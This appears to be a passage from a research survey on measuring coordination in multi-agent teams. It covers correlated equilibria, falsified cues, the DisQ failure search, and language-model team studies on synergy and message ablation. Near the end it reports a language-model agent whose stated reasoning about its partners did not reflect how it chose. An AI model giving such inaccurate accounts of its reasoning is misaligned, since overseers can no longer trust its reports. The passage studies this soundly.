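Game theorists call arrangements like the one in task one correlated equilibria. In such an equilibrium, each player receives a signal and acts on it, and no player could do better by acting differently as long as the others keep following their signals. The signals may be related, so the players' actions can be too. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, showed that such an equilibrium must result if it is common knowledge that all the players maximise their expected utility, and if their beliefs differ only because their information differs.

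The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* gives the condition formally. In slightly simplified notation, it is

E[ uᵢ(s) | Iᵢ ] ≥ E[ uᵢ(gᵢ, s₋ᵢ) | Iᵢ ],

where uᵢ is player i's payoff, s the rules that all the players follow, s₋ᵢ the other players' rules, Iᵢ what player i knows, and gᵢ any other rule that player i could base on the same signal.

In task one, an agent that sees S = 1 knows that its partner will choose 1, so it should choose 1 too. The same reasoning works for any signal that both agents see, so a fresh shared toss is as good as S. Copying S also satisfies the condition in task two, but there it is the best choice even if the partner chooses at random. Giving both agents the same false value reveals this difference in why the signal is worth following.

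Researchers who design teams of agents sometimes add such a signal deliberately and call it a correlation device. *Optimizing Memory-Bounded Controllers for Decentralized POMDPs* (2012) gives the example of a coin flip that both agents see before each action.

*Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives an example in which two agents without memory choose A or B at each step. In one state they earn R only if both choose A, in the other only if both choose B, and otherwise they lose R. They can't tell which state they are in. If they choose randomly and independently, they lose R/2 per step on average. If a shared coin flip decides whether both choose A or both choose B, they average zero.

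Agents that can remember their last action do even better. If they know that the game starts in the first state, they can alternate between AA and BB and earn R at every step. The paper proves that, for a given starting state, agents with enough memory can always do at least as well without the device. A team may therefore ignore an available public cue because a fixed convention works as well. Replacing one or both agents' copies of the cue would then have no effect.

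### Cues that both align and inform

Most real cues are useful for both reasons. Suppose two StarCraft units face a weak enemy and a strong one, and can see from the enemies' health which is which. The team scores 1 if both attack the weak enemy, 0.6 if both attack the strong one, and 0.2 if they split their fire.

With true health values, they score 1. If a coin toss decides which enemy appears weaker and both units see the same result, they attack together but choose the wrong enemy half the time, so they average 0.8. If each sees a separate toss, both attack the weak enemy in a quarter of battles and both attack the strong one in another quarter. In the remaining half, they split. The average is

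0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

Shared false information accounts for 0.2 of the total loss of 0.5, and disagreement accounts for the other 0.3. An experimenter who falsified only one unit's view would see the score fall from 1 to 0.6 but couldn't tell how much of that drop came from false information and how much from disagreement.

Teammates can also do worse when they agree on false information than when they disagree. Suppose two agents search for an object hidden in one of two rooms, and the team scores 1 if either finds it. If each agent chooses a room by its own coin toss, at least one of them finds the object 75% of the time. If both use the same toss, they search the same room and find it only 50% of the time. The second part of the loss is then −0.25.

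In Andam and colleagues' other illustration, two agents must surround a moving object, and its position is a cue of this mixed kind. If both agents receive the same false position, they will converge on an empty spot. The reward will fall even though they agree, so the fall isn't evidence that the position serves only to inform them. The experimenter also needs the condition in which each agent receives a different false position.

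An experimenter can easily construct a consistent false value for a single number that looks the same from everywhere, such as an enemy's health, but still has to decide how that value changes during the battle. Adding a fixed amount to one enemy's health and subtracting it from another's lets the units see damage as they inflict it. However, an enemy could then die while it appeared to have health left, or keep shooting while it appeared to have none.

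Position is harder to alter because each agent observes it relative to itself. To make an enemy appear 2 units further east, the experimenter has to change the enemy's relative position in every agent's observation, and the false position may be visible to one agent but out of sight for another. For agents that see through cameras at different angles, the experimenter would have to redraw every image, including shadows and whatever the object hides.

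In a simulator, one solution is to alter a copy of the whole state and compute every agent's observation from that copy, while the real game continues unchanged. The agents then see the same false world from their own positions. If no such world fits what they would normally see, the experimenter can't fully separate the effects of disagreement from those of false information.

### Searching for failures without falsifying anything

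Agents may also disagree when their observations are accurate. Gross and colleagues use such disagreement to search for starting positions from which a team is likely to fail. Their method, DisQ, is designed for agents trained with deep Q-learning, which estimates future rewards with a network instead of a table. Agents with a shared reward should expect roughly the same total, so the method looks for states where one expects, say, 100 and another only 20. For each starting state, it calculates

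G(s) = Σ |Qᵢ − Qⱼ|, summed over all pairs of agents,

where Qᵢ is agent i's estimate for its best action. It then runs an episode only if G is above a threshold that about 90% of starting states fall below.

An episode counted as a failure if its reward was in roughly the lowest 5% for random starting positions. The best result came from Speaker Listener, where one agent sends messages and the other has to move to the right landmark. DisQ was combined with a genetic search, which breeds new starting positions from the worst ones found so far. With separately trained agents, the combination produced 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, or 22.7%, compared with 10.8% for the genetic search alone. The method can also find fewer failures. When three agents with a shared network had to cover three landmarks, selecting random starting positions by their gap reduced the failure rate from 5.0% to 3.4%.

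Because low reward alone can't identify a coordination failure, Gross and colleagues also counted events that suggest poor coordination, in 25,000 episodes per configuration:

| Event | Networks | Share of failures | Share of other episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents covering landmarks collide | Shared | 22.1% | 15.9% |
| | Separate | 47.6% | 21.7% |
| The listener ends nearest the wrong landmark | Shared | 98.6% | 64.5% |
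| | Separate | 99.2% | 64.4% |

These events are more common in failures, but they don't show the cause. One agent may cause a collision by swerving into another that is behaving sensibly. A listener may end up at the wrong landmark because the speaker sent the wrong message, or because the listener misread the right message or moved badly. More than half of the failures in the landmark-covering task involved no collision.

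The gap can arise even when the agents' choices don't conflict. In the standard version of Speaker Listener, the speaker knows which landmark is the goal but can't see how far away it is, while the listener can see the distances. If all the landmarks are unusually far from the listener, the listener should expect less reward than the speaker does. DisQ would then select a start that is difficult even for a perfectly coordinated pair.

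Teams also failed without the gap ever reaching the threshold. When two agents had to cover landmarks, this happened in 73.8% of failures if they shared a network and in 18.2% if they had separate networks.

An experimenter could look for the cause of a failure by replaying it and changing one agent's actions at a time. If two agents head for the same landmark, redirecting either of them to the free one fixes the failure, which suggests that their choices were incompatible. If one agent drifts away from both landmarks while the other correctly covers one, only redirecting the first agent helps, which suggests that the first agent made the error. Some failures will remain ambiguous because a capable agent can sometimes make up for its partner's mistake.

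## Language-model agents: coordination or a common reaction to the same feedback

The agents in the earlier experiments mostly learned their policies by playing a game many times. Researchers now also build teams from large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can attempt a new task from written instructions. Each agent observes the world through its prompt, the text it receives before it acts. The prompt may contain the rules, the history of play and messages from teammates, so an experimenter can falsify a cue by editing the text.

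### A guessing game with one shared hint

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses a game in which ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the guesses add up to a hidden target. After each round, all the agents are told only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't send messages, and they don't know what the others guessed or how many others there are. The game therefore gives agents a public cue, the feedback, but no partner cues.

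Riedl compared three prompts:

- **Plain.** The agent receives the rules, its own past guesses and the feedback. The prompt tells it to use binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the range that is still possible.
- **Persona.** The prompt also describes a character for the agent to play, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music.
- **Persona and others.** The prompt adds that, as a secondary approach, the agent should think about what the others might guess and adjust its own guess to complement theirs.

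He ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each prompt, 600 in all. He then ran 100 groups per prompt with each of four other models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3.

Agents that all follow the same strategy usually lose this game. Suppose the target is 173 and all ten agents follow binary search exactly. They guess 25, 12, 18, 15, 16 and then 17, for totals of 250, 120, 180, 150, 160 and 170. Since 17 is too low and 18 is too high, they can't reach the target by all guessing the same whole number. They could win if seven guessed 17 and three guessed 18.

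But a win is weak evidence of coordination, because agents can differ without responding to each other. If each one tosses a coin to choose between 17 and 18, exactly three choose 18 with probability 120/1,024, or 12%. Over ten such rounds, the group would win 71% of the time. Language models also choose their words partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. In Riedl's preliminary experiments, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds of winning by about 50%.

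### Synergy

Riedl looked for evidence in the recorded guesses instead. He measured synergy, which is information about the group's future that agents carry only jointly. The simplest example is the exclusive-or of two bits. Two agents each toss a coin, and Y is 1 if the results differ:

| X₁ | X₂ | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who knows only X₁ still has a 50% chance of guessing Y, and the same goes for X₂. Someone who knows both can work out Y exactly. A method called partial information decomposition splits what the two agents reveal about Y into four parts:

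I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

For the exclusive-or, the synergistic part is 1 bit and the other parts are 0. If both agents copied a light and Y were the light's state, the redundant part would be 1 bit, because either agent alone would reveal Y.

One of Riedl's measures applies this to pairs of agents, asking how much their current guesses jointly reveal about their next ones. Another uses the group's error V, the total minus the target:

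S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁),

where Xₖ,ₜ is agent k's guess in round t, relative to an equal share of the target. If S is positive, the current error predicts the next one better than the agents' separate contributions do when added together.

Synergy can arise between agents that never consider each other. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, and a referee announces only whether their choices differed. Both then play 1 if the choices differed and 0 if they matched. Each agent's next choice is the exclusive-or of the two current ones, so the synergy is 1 bit, although both agents respond only to the referee's announcement.

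The feedback in Riedl's game works like the referee, because it depends on everyone's guesses and affects everyone's next guess. An agent that guesses lower after "too high" is responding to what the others did, much as a cook responds to a pot its partner has filled. If this helps the group win, it counts as coordination in the narrower sense. Riedl also looks for agents that take on different roles and complement each other.

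### What the groups did

| GPT-4.1 groups | Plain | Persona | Persona and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| p-value for synergy in predicting the group's error | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| p-value for three agents jointly predicting the group's next error | 0.97 | 0.85 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Riedl found synergy with all three prompts, but the evidence was weakest with the prompt that required agents to think about the others. For the group's error, the evidence comes from pooling the groups. Only about 3.5% of the groups had a p-value below 0.05 when tested individually, fewer than the 5% expected by chance.

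The third prompt stood out in the last row. Knowing what three agents guessed helped predict the group's next error, but no more than knowing what the most predictive two guessed. Riedl concludes that these agents settled into a stable pattern by aligning with the group's overall signal, rather than through more complex links among them. Agents that reacted in the same way to shared feedback could produce a similar pattern.

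The prompts did not significantly change how often GPT-4.1 groups won. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, groups won 60% of games with the plain prompt, 75% with personas, and 71% with the instruction to think about others. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 11%, 14% and 5.5%. Riedl also estimated how much the instruction helped GPT-4.1 groups by increasing their synergy, but the effect was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053).

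### What each shuffle breaks

To find out how much synergy would appear by chance, Riedl shuffled the recorded guesses and recalculated the measures. He describes three ways of doing this:

| Shuffle | What it preserves | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Swap guesses among the agents within each round | Each round's total, and the order of the totals | Which agent made which guess |
| Shift each agent's guesses in time separately | Each agent's own pattern over time | Which guesses came in the same round |
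| Reorder blocks of rounds, moving all the agents together | Which guesses came in the same round, and the order within a block | The order of the blocks |

The first shuffle tests for lasting roles. If one agent always guesses low and another always guesses high, swapping their guesses removes the pattern. But a persona could make an agent guess low in every round whatever the others did, so a lasting role may be only a fixed habit.

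The main text describes the second shuffle, and the appendix describes the third. The main tests use blocks. Reordering the rounds in the same way for every agent keeps the guesses from each round together. The comparison therefore tests whether the order of the rounds matters, which it will in any group that reacts to feedback.

Shifting the agents separately has the same problem as the shuffled baselines in the benchmark audit, because it breaks the agents' link to the feedback as well as any link between them.

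Riedl therefore added a baseline without coordination. He simulated agents that follow binary search exactly and removed their predicted behaviour from the real guesses. In a version of the pair test that sorted guesses into three levels instead of two, only the groups told to think about others still showed synergy (p = 0.025, compared with 0.999 for plain prompts and 0.896 for personas). He takes this as evidence that agents in those groups complemented each other in a way that feedback alone doesn't explain.

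This is the study's most relevant result, but it is fragile. A p-value of 0.025 would not be significant after a Holm correction for the three prompts. When Riedl removed simple time trends instead of the binary-search behaviour, the pattern reversed, and only these groups failed (p = 0.991). The simulated agents are also more predictable than real ones, which choose partly at random.

### Conclusions that need an intervention

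Shuffling can show that guesses fit together more closely than they would by chance, but not what an agent would have guessed if the others had acted differently, or whether the group would then have won less often. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, likewise treat detecting synergy and identifying its cause as separate steps.

The three prompts are an intervention, so Riedl can conclude that the instruction to think about others changed the agents' guesses. But the instruction also makes the prompt longer and asks for step-by-step thought, and either of these could change how an agent guesses.

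Replacing the feedback would be a more direct test. This is a suggestion, and Riedl did not run it:

1. Record the feedback that one group received.
2. Start ten new agents with the same prompts and target, and give all of them the recorded feedback whatever they guess.
3. Compare their synergy and their winning totals with those of ordinary groups over the same number of rounds.

The new agents still share a public cue, but their guesses no longer affect it. Any synergy that remains must come from reacting to the same feedback or from the agents' own habits. If the groups told to think about others adapt to one another, false feedback should reduce their wins more than it reduces the wins of groups given the plain prompt. The agents are unlikely to notice the change, because genuine feedback in this game often seems inconsistent too.

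### Removing messages and measuring the score

Other researchers have changed what language-model agents receive from their teammates and then measured the team's performance. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) describes probably the best example, ALEM, a survival game in which teams of three gather resources, make tools and fight. Some tasks require several agents to act on the same target in the same step, or one agent to finish what another has started within a short time.

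The researchers score these coordination tasks separately from the rest of the game, as percentages of the maximum reward for each. On the hardest setting, they removed one component of the agents at a time, using 10 runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 20 for Gemma 4 31B:

| Change | Gemini: coordination | Gemini: other tasks | Gemma: coordination | Gemma: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
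| No messages | 5.3 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| No private notes | 13.1 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Reasoning reduced (Gemini) or off (Gemma) | 9.7 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 4.6 |

Without messages, both teams lost more than half of their coordination score, while their scores on other tasks changed much less. This helps to rule out the possibility that the altered prompt confused the agents in general, since they would then probably have done worse at everything, as they did with less reasoning.

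However, removing the message channel also stops agents from writing messages, and writing down a plan may help the agent that writes it. That benefit is unlikely to explain the whole drop, since removing private notes did less damage. A stricter test would let agents keep writing messages but replace the ones they receive with messages from a different run.

Messages don't help every team. In a simulated search described in *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (2025), agents rescued all 35 victims in an average of 731 steps with messages and 718 without. Removing their memory increased the average to 1,062.

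An average can also hide a strong dependence on messages. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), one agent passes its work to another. Removing the first agent's message lowered the second agent's accuracy by 20.7 to 25.4 percentage points when the first agent was right, and raised it by 1.7 to 10.9 points when the first agent was wrong. If the first agent were right a third of the time, a loss of 21 points in those cases and a gain of 10.5 in the others would cancel, so the reward drop would be zero even though the second agent relied on the messages throughout.

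Exchanging messages also lets agents use more computation. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) controls for this by comparing agents that debate with agents that reconsider their answers alone. Debate was little better than a vote among agents using the same amount of computation, and it led to more shared errors.

### Silence, unrelated text and a partner's words

Removing or falsifying a message also changes the prompt in other ways. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) measured some of these side effects in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*. Two copies of a model play ten rounds of a game in which each chooses A or B. In some games, each sends the other one sentence before every round. Across four types of game, with payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5, messages raised the average payoff by 0.40 to 1.04 points per agent per round. Messages also reduced how often agents changed their choice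 between rounds, from 63.8% to 18.9%.

The researchers then replayed recorded games, changing only the latest message, and calculated how likely the agent was to switch. The table shows the reduction in switching compared with no message, in percentage points, for two of the four models:

| Text in place of the partner's message | Qwen 2.5 7B | Granite 3.3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None replaced (the real message) | 12.94 | −0.75 |
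| The agent's own message, labelled as its partner's | 13.13 | 0.25 |
| Unrelated text, labelled as its partner's | −8.19 | −10.92 |
| Unrelated text without that label | 7.39 | 2.42 |

In all four models, unrelated text labelled as the partner's caused more switching than silence did. Granite switched about as often with the partner's real message as with silence, but about 10 points less than with the unrelated text. An experimenter who compared the real message only with unrelated text could therefore conclude that the message reduced switching, when the unrelated text had increased it.

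The agent's own words worked as well as its partner's, although they can't have told it anything new about its partner. This suggests that the agent was responding to a statement of that kind rather than learning what its partner intended. But the two players are copies of one model and may have written nearly the same sentence, in which case the swap changed very little. The replays also measure shifts in actions, so they don't show whether the false messages would have lowered the payoff.

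Even a real message can have effects unrelated to its content. In *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026), between 4% and 30% of the agents' answers changed when they received a helper's message about a different question.

A language model may also recognise that a replacement message doesn't fit and start to distrust its partner. Several studies try to make the replacement less conspicuous. *LatBridge* (2026) takes it from the same type of task and matches the original's length. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026), a study of safety in language-model teams, starts from the same recorded history each time and compares a real message, a hidden one and a neutral one in the same format.

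Falsifying a partner's reported action requires similar care. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) studies a game in which players choose between hunting a stag together and catching a hare alone. The experimenters reverse some agents' choices both in the record that the others read and in the game itself, so a lower score could come from the false record or from the changed action.

### Copies that choose alike

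Two copies of one model may act in step without responding to each other. In one game that Lorè and colleagues tested, one action was always better for both players. Yet in 591 of 600 pairs of Qwen agents playing without messages, both agents switched between A and B every round. In 73.4% of those pairs, the agents switched in step, both choosing A in one round and B in the next.

This looks like synchronisation, but a shared habit could produce it. Suppose two agents favour the same opening action, each independently choosing it 84% of the time, and then switch every round. They start alike with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or 73%, and stay in step from then on. The real agents could see each other's past choices, but copying them can't explain the result, because two agents that each copied the other's last move would never switch if they started alike.

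To measure how often two copies of a model choose the same action without contact, an experimenter can give them the same prompts in separate runs and count the matches. Only agreement above that rate needs an explanation involving contact between the copies.

Mixing models is another way to remove the similarity. Tessera and colleagues tested six mixed teams in ALEM and compared each team's score with the average its models achieved in teams of copies. The mixed teams scored 3.3 percentage points lower on coordination tasks, but 1.1 points higher on other tasks. Copies may have done better at coordination because they tend to choose alike, or because they understand each other's messages more easily. Removing messages from both kinds of team could help separate these explanations, since an advantage from choosing alike should remain.

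### Agents that talk about their partners

Language models can describe their reasoning, but their descriptions may not show what determined their choices. In Riedl's game, one agent told to think about the others wrote, "If my compañeros are clever, they'll flank me with 8 and 10." It then chose the midpoint, as binary search required. It had no information about any other agent's guess, and writing about the others doesn't show that it took them into account when choosing.

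In ALEM, 41.1% of Gemini's messages told teammates what to do, compared with 31.1% of Gemma's. These counts describe only what the senders wrote. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) applies to language models the distinction between positive signalling and positive listening, the second of which depends on the receiver. An experimenter can also test an agent's explanation by editing what the agent sees. If an agent says it is guessing low because its partner guessed high, the experimenter can edit the record to show a low guess and check whether the agent's guess changes as well as its explanation.
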